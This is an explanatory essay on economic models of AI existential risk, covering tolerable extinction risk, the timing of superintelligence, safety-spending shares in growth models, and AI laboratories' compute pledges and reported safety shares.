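In Growiec and Prettner's model, the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and at 5 to 40 percent with one. Their preferred case assumes 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and risk aversion of γ = 1.5. In that case, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. The planner would also accept certain extinction if it were at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never develops the AI. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction.

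Most of the gap between 0.28 percent and Jones's figures comes from the different values placed on life. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000, apparently in dollars a year, and a utility function in which life is worth nothing at a consumption of 1. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million. The last column below keeps the paper's growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does.

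| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk in the paper | Tolerable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

With the usual value of life, the model supports caution but not near-total refusal.

This change weakens the paper's conclusion about safety spending less, because that conclusion assumes logarithmic utility, which places more value on growth than the preferred γ of 1.5 does. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. An economy growing at 30 percent a year makes up an eightfold drop in consumption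 in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, and the figure can't serve as a budget for today's economy.

Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in safety "colossal" and cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Their calculation is good evidence that removing the whole risk would be worth far more than $50 million.

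### Waiting for safer AI

So far the planner has had to choose between AI at its present level of risk and no AI at all. Jones concedes that it may be better to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk, and that his cutoffs apply once the risk can't fall any further.

The break-even formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the planner can launch the AI now, with a one-time risk δ, or wait while safety work reduces that risk. Waiting postpones the benefits, and the discount rate ρ sets the cost of postponing them. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than

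ρ · (δ* − δ).

For a tenfold rise in consumption with γ = 2, δ* is 13 percent. If the risk is now 5 percent and the discount rate is 2 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.16 percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points in the first year, so the planner should wait.

More generally, if the risk falls at a proportional rate k, the planner should launch when it reaches ρδ*/(ρ + k). In this example that is about 2 percent, a sixth of what the planner would accept if the choice were now or never. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk falls from 28 to about 4 percent. A planner who starts from a 10 percent risk would wait about fifteen years with γ = 2 and about eight years with logarithmic utility. The calculation assumes that safety work keeps making progress and that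 nobody else launches first. If waiting brings no progress, k is zero and the acceptable risk is again δ*.

Houlden adds similar options to Jones's model of yearly risk. He first lets the economy grow at 2 percent after society switches the AI off. With 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 to 15 years for nearly logarithmic utility. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI, because the economy would get part of that growth without it.

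Houlden's results for a six-month pause are mixed. He assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth and that the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In the most favourable case, with low curvature, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3 percent, but in several others the loss from delay outweighs the gain in safety. When he let the planner choose the length of the pause, he at first found that cautious preferences justified none. In August 2025 he reported an error in that calculation, and the corrected code gives a pause in cases where he had found none. He also points out that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to make AI safer.

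### When people die while society waits

Waiting looks much worse if successful AI could save the people who would otherwise die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) bases its analysis on this possibility. It counts only people now alive, who have on average 40 years left. It assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), medicine would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

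Suppose launching the AI has probability x of killing everyone and otherwise raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. The launch then raises life expectancy overall if (1 − x)·1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If the AI adds only 20 years, the cutoff is 33 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it.

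Once Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the acceptable risk falls well below 97 percent. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of waiting, and this replaces the discount rate in the waiting formula. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. This matches Bostrom's optimal waits of eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. If safety work halves the risk every year, the threshold for launching is about 3 percent. If it removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, the threshold is 69 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

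Bostrom then adds a 3 percent discount rate and assumes that life is twice as good after the launch and that people value early extra years more than later ones. If the risk starts between 20 and 80 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the risk at launch is still 18 to 21 percent.

Bostrom's practical advice depends on when safety work is most productive. He expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the remaining risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. Work on earlier systems lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 percent a year in his scenarios, so he often recommends hurrying to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) and pausing just before its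 full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying would be weaker if early safety work were more productive than he assumes, or if haste made the finished system more dangerous.

A planner who cares about humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans would wait much longer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighs the danger of launching AGI against the background risk of extinction from other causes. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing no faster, in percentage terms, than the background risk accumulates. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the planner should wait until the AI risk is about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years, whereas Bostrom's planner waits eight months. Even so, Binder was surprised by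 how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse counting only existing people as his all-things-considered view, but he regards it as one part of a more plausible view. His *Astronomical Waste*, which counted all possible lives, put safety far ahead of speed.

Among people now alive, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. Some older people still oppose an early launch because they think the danger is too great. One is the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

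### Going ahead and paying for safety

A society that accepts some risk from AI can still want a large safety budget, just as a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery still has good reason to pay for a better surgeon. In the share formula, s/(1 − s) = η·δ·v, the benefits of AI raise v, the value of surviving. An optimist about AI should therefore spend more on safety than a pessimist who sees the same risk and the same risk elasticity η.

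In the earlier example, with a 1 percent risk and an elasticity of 0.5, the planner spent 7 percent of GDP on safety. If survivors will be ten times as rich, that share rises to about 9 percent with logarithmic utility and 8 percent with γ = 2. With Bostrom's long lifespans and a 3 percent discount rate, it rises to about 12 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the planner with logarithmic utility would still choose the tenfold gain over having no AI, and would spend about half of GDP on safety if the elasticity stayed at 0.5.

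These shares assume that the money comes out of consumption. If a laboratory takes compute from capability research instead, the cost is a later launch, and the waiting formula gives the price. At a risk of 5 percent, a month's delay has to lower the risk by this much to be worthwhile:

| Planner | Reduction needed for each month of delay |
|---|---|
| Tenfold consumption, γ = 2 | 0.013 percentage points |
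| Tenfold consumption, logarithmic utility | 0.04 percentage points |
| Bostrom's lifespans, living people only | 0.19 percentage points |

Bostrom's planner therefore requires about fourteen times as much added safety as the cautious planner does to accept a month's delay. This is a reason to take compute for safety from customer services where possible, since that need not delay the launch. It is also a reason to change safety's share of compute over time. If safety research is most productive on the finished system, a laboratory following Bostrom's plan would put most of its research compute into capabilities until it had AGI, then move nearly all of it to safety for the length of the pause.

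## The case that growing wealth pays for safety

Some growth theorists think growth and safety conflict less in the long run, because people will pay more to stay alive as they get richer. Growth would then raise the share of resources a society wants to spend on safety, and faster growth could shorten the dangerous period.

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) begins with a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which almost every new idea makes people richer but a few could cause an enormous loss of life. Jones asks whether a society should keep looking for new ideas forever. Under many standard assumptions about preferences, including logarithmic utility, it should eventually put safety ahead of growth. The best growth rate is then well below the feasible one, and sometimes zero. If researchers can also develop life-saving technologies, a rich society would put more of its resources into that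 work.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019, often cited in its 2020 version) applied this reasoning to threats to humanity as a whole. In Jones's model, life-saving goods lower each person's chance of dying. Aschenbrenner made consumption a source of danger, which safety spending counteracts. He also made the danger depend on total consumption and safety spending instead of the amounts per person, since the risk of a nuclear winter depends on the number of warheads, however many people there are.

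### Workers, scientists and the hazard

Everyone in Aschenbrenner's model is a worker or a scientist in either the consumption sector or the safety sector. Workers produce goods, and scientists find ideas that make the workers in their sector more productive. Safety goods include pollution control, arms treaties and laboratory equipment that prevents outbreaks. The planner decides how many people become scientists and how to split both groups between the sectors.

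The yearly hazard is

δ = k · C^ε · Q^(−β),

where C is total consumption, Q is total safety output and k is a constant. One percent more consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by about β percent. So β is a risk elasticity, and Aschenbrenner assumes that it is the same at every level of spending, unlike in Jones's risk function.

If society keeps a fixed share of its people working on safety, consumption C and safety output Q eventually grow at the same rate, and the hazard is then proportional to C^(ε−β), which is the scale effect. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling both consumption and safety output raises the hazard by 7 percent. To keep the hazard constant while consumption doubles, society would need 2.5 times as much safety output.

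| | Fixed safety share | Planner's choice, γ of 1 or less | Planner's choice, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard settles above zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain | Hazard eventually falls to zero, so humanity may survive |
| ε far above β | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

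If ε is below β, a growing economy gets safer without any special effort. The planner may then reduce the safety share over time, unless γ is well above 1. The share matters most in the middle row, where a rising share can prevent the disaster that a fixed share leads to.

The bottom row comes from a limit on how fast safety output can grow. New ideas come from people in this model, so output per person grows at R times the rate of population growth, n, where R measures the returns to research. Even with nearly everyone in the safety sector, total safety output grows at only (1 + R)n. Total consumption has to grow at n, or people get steadily poorer. The hazard therefore keeps rising if

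(ε − β)/β > R.

Aschenbrenner cites estimates of R between 0.5 and 2. If R is 0.5 and ε is 0.75, any β below 0.5 makes catastrophe inevitable. With his illustrative values, the left-hand side is 0.33, not far below the limit of 0.5.

His evidence that ε is above β is indirect. Over the past century output has grown greatly, technological danger seems to have grown too, and the share of effort going to safety has probably risen. Under his formula, this can happen only if ε is above β. But he found no good data on safety spending. The formula also assumes ε and β are constant. They could change as technologies mature or as society switches to less dangerous goods, so the case that looks hopeless today might become manageable.

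### Why the share rises and the risk later falls

The planner moves workers into safety until one more would do as much good in either sector. If ℓ is the fraction of workers producing consumption goods, this gives

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = β · δ · v/(1 − ε · δ · v).

This is the earlier share formula with a new term in the denominator. Consumption adds to the hazard, so giving some of it up is a smaller loss, and the share is somewhat higher. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, a year of life is worth four years of consumption, and the discount rate is 2 percent. Then survival is worth about 190 years of consumption, and about 6 percent of workers should be employed in safety.

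As the economy grows, the scale effect raises δ. If γ is above 1, growth also raises v. With γ at 1.5, for example, quadrupling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 4 times yearly consumption to 10 times. This happens at any discount rate, so even people who care little about the distant future eventually want much more safety.

While people are fairly poor, they spend little on safety, and the hazard rises with the size of the economy. Once safety output grows fast enough to outweigh this effect, the hazard falls. Aschenbrenner calls this inverted U the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. If he is right, humanity may now be wealthy enough to destroy itself while still too poor to spend much on safety.

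Risk takes a long time to start falling in his simulation. Someone looking only at the few hundred years around the present would probably see risk only rising. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is 19.3 percent.

Aschenbrenner then doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent for thirty years, which leaves the economy permanently larger. The hazard is higher at first, but society moves people into safety sooner, and the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. Growth helps only if it makes people permanently richer, however. When he follows forty years of 2 percent population growth with forty years of none, the economy ends up no larger than it would have been, and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points.

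### State risk and transition risk

Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who had supervised Aschenbrenner's project, later rebuilt the model with him. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) drops the workers, scientists and growing population. Technology, A, improves at a given rate, and the planner chooses the fraction x of potential output that people consume. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as output lost through bans on dangerous products. The hazard is k·A^a·x^b, with b greater than a, so society can always lower it by holding consumption constant and putting all its new capacity into safety.

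In this version, technology raises the hazard directly. This partly answers an objection by Thorstad, described in a *Summary* of his work, that the danger in Aschenbrenner's original model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology.

The revised paper also separates state risk from transition risk, which respond differently to speed. *State vs step risk* uses asteroids as an example of state risk. A collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Nuclear stockpiles create the same kind of exposure. Transition risk comes from the advance itself, such as running an experiment for the first time.

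Write Ȧ for the speed of progress, in units of technology per year. Crossing a small step dA takes dA/Ȧ years, so the cumulative hazard from state risk over the whole path is

H = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA.

If technology advances twice as fast at every level, H halves, because society spends half as long at each level. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward, which corresponds to an H of 0.43. Halving H would raise the chance of survival to 81 percent.

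In the simplest kind of transition risk, each unit of progress carries a fixed danger m(A), so the yearly hazard is m(A)·Ȧ. The speed then cancels out:

H = ∫ m(A) · Ȧ · (1/Ȧ) dA = ∫ m(A) dA.

Doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger and halves the number of years, leaving the total unchanged. Jones's Russian roulette works in this way.

The first integral also shows why permanent stagnation is dangerous when existing technology carries risk. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

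Speed can improve the chance of survival only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any ordinary speed. The planner's response to growing wealth is a reason to expect this fall, again if γ is above 1. As people get richer, the value of the future then levels off, while a given percentage of consumption matters less and less. The planner balances the two by letting the hazard fall in proportion to c^(1−γ). The hazard eventually falls by 29 percent with each doubling of consumption if γ is 1.5, and by half if γ is 2. With logarithmic utility, it falls too slowly to keep H finite.

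The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It assumes 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate, a γ of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today. The planner spends nothing on safety until about 2050, then about 12 percent of potential consumption ten years later and about 70 percent a century later. People still consume about twice as much at the end of that century as at its start, because technology has become more than seven times as productive.

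A sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of survival from 65 to 65.7 percent. This is a small gain for a 22 percent increase in productivity, but it comes in addition to higher consumption.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in the latest revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk.

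The main condition is that some risky technology already exists. According to passages quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of growth, very fast growth becomes dangerous and the safest growth rate is finite. But that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple case makes this concrete. Suppose existing technology causes a hazard of p a year and new development causes q·g² a year, where g is the growth rate. Society has to cross a stretch of technology of length L, after which it is safe. The crossing takes L/g years, so

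H = L · (p/g + q · g),

which is smallest when g = √(p/q). The answer depends on how much of today's hazard comes from things that already exist. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post that announced Aschenbrenner's draft, Trammell guesses that most of it does, and uses 80 percent as an illustration.

| Share of today's hazard from existing technology | Safest growth rate, if growth is now 2 percent |
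|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent |
| 20 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.2 percent |

The first row will seem plausible to someone who worries mainly about nuclear arsenals. If you think nearly all the danger comes from building more capable AI, your view is closer to the last row, where slowing down by a factor of ten is safest.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss several exceptions themselves. If all the risk is transition risk, stopping is the safest choice, because society never runs the later experiments. Short of stopping, suppose the hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ (zeta), written Ȧ^ζ. With policy held fixed, doubling the speed then multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1), so going faster lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

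A planner who is already paying for safety pays more when progress speeds up, so a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before safety spending begins, the limit is 1. The higher limit depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. It would not hold for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present this result as an illustration of what policy can do, and warn that other plausible models might not produce it.

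In their paper's model, growth leads to safety largely because richer societies regulate dangerous technology more severely. A society that grew quickly without tightening regulation would not get this benefit. So the paper is not a case against regulation either, although the 2PM newsletter concludes from it that speed, rather than waiting, gets rid of risk.

### Rivalry and free-riding

Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes under the forum post, mainly objects that treating risk policy as the choice of one global planner amounts to "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would have no reason to keep nuclear weapons or detonate them in wars. Countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat by other countries. Shulman thinks that if governments could solve these conflicts and understood the risks, the world could already combine high consumption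 with very low existential risk.

Aschenbrenner concedes that real safety spending is unlikely to be optimal, because countries can leave the cost to others. He defends the planner's path as the ideal that institutions will probably aim at over the very long run, and as a limit on what even perfect institutions could get an impatient public to support, but not as a prediction for any particular country. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth.

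Their own simulation suggests that free-riding alone could cut the chance of survival from 65 to roughly 30 percent. This assumes that every government counts only a quarter of the benefit that its safety spending brings to the world. Safety spending then starts about 45 years later than under the planner, when the hazard is about two and a half times as high as at the planner's starting date. The hazard still falls eventually, because governments continue to value safety more as their people get richer.

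Rivalry is harder to account for in the model than free-riding. A government that free-rides spends too little on safety, while a government in an arms race uses its additional wealth to create danger. This would mean a higher ε in Aschenbrenner's formula, and if ε is high enough, the hazard never starts to fall. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest where competition drives the development of a technology, as it does with AI.

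One could reply that impatience does more harm than national self-interest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so valuing benefits to foreigners as much as its own might multiply what it would pay for safety by about four. Valuing future generations equally could multiply it by far more. But caring about the distant future can make rivals fight harder to control it, so patience would not necessarily end an arms race.

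### Speeding up AI alone

In these models, growth speeds up all at once dangerous technology, protective technology and the wealth that pays for safety. But moving a laboratory's chips from safety research to capability research speeds up capability work and slows safety work.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how speeding up technology without speeding up safety can be fatal. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. They also point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more for safety than changing the speed of all research.

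AI development resembles this example to the extent that laws, institutions and safety research advance at their own pace. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft cites two arguments that they lag behind. Wei Dai argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives safety work more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. If Yudkowsky is right, cheaper chips increase the danger even when everyone has access to them.

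Alex Holness-Tofts, who helped with research for an earlier version of the revised paper, replies to Dai in the same discussion that the resources devoted to safety matter more than the time available, because a poor and reckless society would not necessarily use extra years well. AI could also speed up safety research and make society richer, in which case the effects of accelerating it would be less one-sided. Both points depend on what people do with the time or the wealth, which the integrals leave out.

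The revised model also leaves out the lasting ideas that safety scientists produced in Aschenbrenner's original, and treats safety as a yearly expense with no lasting benefit. A ten-year halt in technology today would therefore only add ten years of hazard, lowering the chance of survival from 65 to about 64 percent. But safety work during the halt would make up for that loss if it reduced all later hazard by just 2.5 percent. In Gan's model of a laboratory, safety knowledge does accumulate, and slowing capabilities can lower total risk.

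The gains from growth may also come too late. Aschenbrenner's gains arrive over centuries, and Holness-Tofts concedes that they never arrive if AI settles humanity's fate within the next 50 to 100 years. He also notes that much faster growth would bring them sooner, but society would still have to spend the new wealth on safety before the danger peaked. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if AI that transforms the economy is close, even a few years in which protective technology gets ahead of dangerous technology could be valuable.

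A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that hurrying makes sense when a very high peak of risk, such as AGI, still lies ahead. For pure state risk, a higher peak is a reason to cross it faster. But the doubt is justified if haste raises the peak or leaves society less prepared for it. The commenter suggests flattening the risk curve by giving safety a larger share of resources while the economy keeps growing. Society would then not have to choose between speeding up and slowing down, but it would have to decide how large safety's share should be now.

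### The safety share today

The two simulations give different safety shares for the present, and both depend on modelling choices. Aschenbrenner chose his parameters so that about 5 percent of workers would work on safety today. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the share today is zero. They say this may be an unappealing result of their risk function, in which the first cut in consumption does only limited good. If the first dollars were extremely effective, the planner would always spend something on safety, and the long-run path would stay the same.

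Actual spending is hard to compare with either figure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly 0.0001 percent of world output. They think this greatly underestimates safety effort as they define it, because it omits regulatory costs and work that also prevents smaller disasters. Even if the true figure were a thousand times as large, it would be about 0.1 percent of world output.

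The theory is more informative about how the share should change. Take the earlier example, where the planner spent 7 percent of GDP on safety. If γ is 2 and nothing else changes, ten years of 2 percent growth would raise the share to about 8.6 percent, and ten years of 10 percent growth to about 18 percent. A fivefold error in the elasticity matters more than either increase, so ordinary growth over the next few years matters little to today's choice.

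Growing richer is also a slow way to get a larger safety budget. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent rise in technology affects policy about as much as a proportional cut in the discount rate. At 2 percent growth, technology takes 35 years to double. If the danger from AI is likely to peak before then, a society that waited to become richer before paying for safety would be too late.

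These shares cover a whole economy's effort against every danger that humans create, from nuclear war to engineered diseases. Both simulations use a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a common benchmark for all such risks that is not based on evidence about AI. Even a planner who accepts the entire argument could not use it to decide whether a laboratory should give safety 5 percent or 50 percent of its research compute.

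## Fixed shares for safety compute: pledges, proposals and what laboratories report

Some AI companies and researchers have pledged or proposed a fixed share of compute for safety without modelling how it would affect the risk. People who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree on a share, and a company can promise it in advance. Compute suits such a rule because outsiders can measure it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

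### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a four-year effort to align superintelligence. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a great deal of compute. More compute would mean more automated researchers, which explains why OpenAI pledged compute but not why it chose 20 percent.

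The pledge was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by one date, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2023, about 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the first figure is 20,000 chips, which would have been 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. "Secured" may also have covered chips on order, but even if it covered everything OpenAI was using by the end of 2024, the pledge would have come to less than 5 percent of its compute at the end of 2025.

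The team apparently never got the smaller amount either. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had not kept the pledge. That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. This changed the promise from a fixed stock of chips to a share of a growing total, and it counted safety work anywhere in the company. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept either version because it published no accounts of its compute use.

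### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For comparison, it cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. The one-third figure reflects a judgement that safety deserves funding on a scale comparable to capabilities. Bengio and his co-authors did not derive it from a model of the optimal share.

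The proposal is for a share of spending, and "ethical use" covers more than preventing catastrophe, so it does not translate neatly into compute. By Epoch AI's figures, a third of Anthropic's 2025 research budget would be about $2.3 billion, if all spending other than compute counts as research. The company could reach that sum by giving safety a third of its research compute and a third of its staff, by giving it 57 percent of its research compute and no staff, or by spending mostly on salaries. Under a budget rule the laboratory chooses the mix, which is an advantage if safety research has enough chips but too few people.

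### What laboratories report

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI used about 12 percent. The two categories may overlap, because AI can do safety research too.

One week is a short sample, so a large training run in that week would have made safety's share look smaller than usual, and a large safety experiment would have made it look larger. Anthropic also decided for itself which work counted as safety. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators inside the firm monitor such figures. It also expects the numbers to change if laboratories coordinate on pacing,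 which means deliberately slowing the most capable models.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a further caveat from the company. Safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model does, so a share of compute doesn't measure the whole safety effort. If a fifth of Anthropic's non-compute spending in 2025 had gone to safety, along with 6 percent of its research compute, safety would have received about 12 percent of the research budget, twice its share of compute. The fifth is invented, since Anthropic's figure covers only compute.

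Some safety work is monitoring rather than research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002 percent of them. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so that rank highest. These checks use compute and plausibly lower risk, but a company could report them as operating costs and leave them out of its research total. Two equally careful laboratories could then publish quite different safety shares.

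Outsiders have had to rely on indirect evidence of how much of their research OpenAI and Google DeepMind devote to safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. It found that safety's share of these publications had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic. Finke warns that the number of posts is a poor measure of effort, and readers found larger problems. The count missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for some of the decline there. One commenter pointed out that the laboratories publish little of their work on improving language models, so a count of publications leaves out much of their capabilities research.

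More is known about how companies divide compute between research and customers, though the figures don't separate out safety. Besides its estimate for Anthropic, Epoch AI has figures from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | 60 percent |
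| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79 percent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95 percent |

A young company with few customers uses nearly all its compute for research. If Z.ai and Anthropic each devoted the same share of research compute to safety, it would therefore be a much larger share of total compute at Z.ai. The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research has probably changed since 2025, because its sales grew very quickly in early 2026.

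### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

The most detailed proposal for fixed shares would change that split by law. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested, as an example, requiring American frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers. They would have to spend at least another 25 percent on safety research that they publish or donate it to safety charities, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

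For a laboratory with Anthropic's 2025 split and its 6 percent of non-customer compute for safety, this would raise the customers' share of all compute from 40 to 70 percent and safety's share from 3.6 to 25 percent. Capability research would lose more than nine-tenths of its compute. The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they slow down, and the safety minimum gives safety five-sixths of the compute that customers don't use.

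Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the proposal would require a company to publish the results of all work done with its safety compute, and nearly all the code. If the company used that compute to improve its models, it would pay for all of the work while its competitors shared the benefit. An auditor could then check that the work had been published, without having to judge each experiment's purpose. But companies would hesitate to run safety experiments on their best unpublished methods, which may be the ones that most need study. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

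It would also start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to about 25 percent. Making the increase depend on results is sensible when nobody has measured safety productivity. The initial 5 percent is modest. If 40 percent of compute went to serving customers, a laboratory like Anthropic would only have to raise safety from 6 to about 8 percent of its research compute.

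Capability spillover weakens the larger minimum. In its model, the group assumes that the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so capabilities progress as if capability research had 10 percent of the chips instead of 5. If the spillover were twice as large, safety research would contribute more to capabilities than capability research did.

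The group itself sees a more basic weakness in any constant percentage, which is that most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. A month is worth more later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with alignment. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause near the end rests on a similar judgement about when safety research is most productive. A company could reduce the problem by giving safety a larger share as its models improve, though this would make the rule more complicated.

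The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to project how much these minimums would slow capabilities. It chose the 70 and 25 percent figures by judgement, after what it calls "the better part of a week" of brainstorming, and describes the whole set of proposals as tentative. The projections don't measure how much the added time would improve safety.

The same group prefers, at least in principle, to limit the risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a maximum. As an illustration, the group supposes that AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and that a risk limit could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it calculates an average limit of about 1 percent a month for each, which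 brings the total risk to 40 percent after about 17 months. If pacing stretched the dangerous period to three years, the monthly limit would have to be about half as high to keep the total the same.

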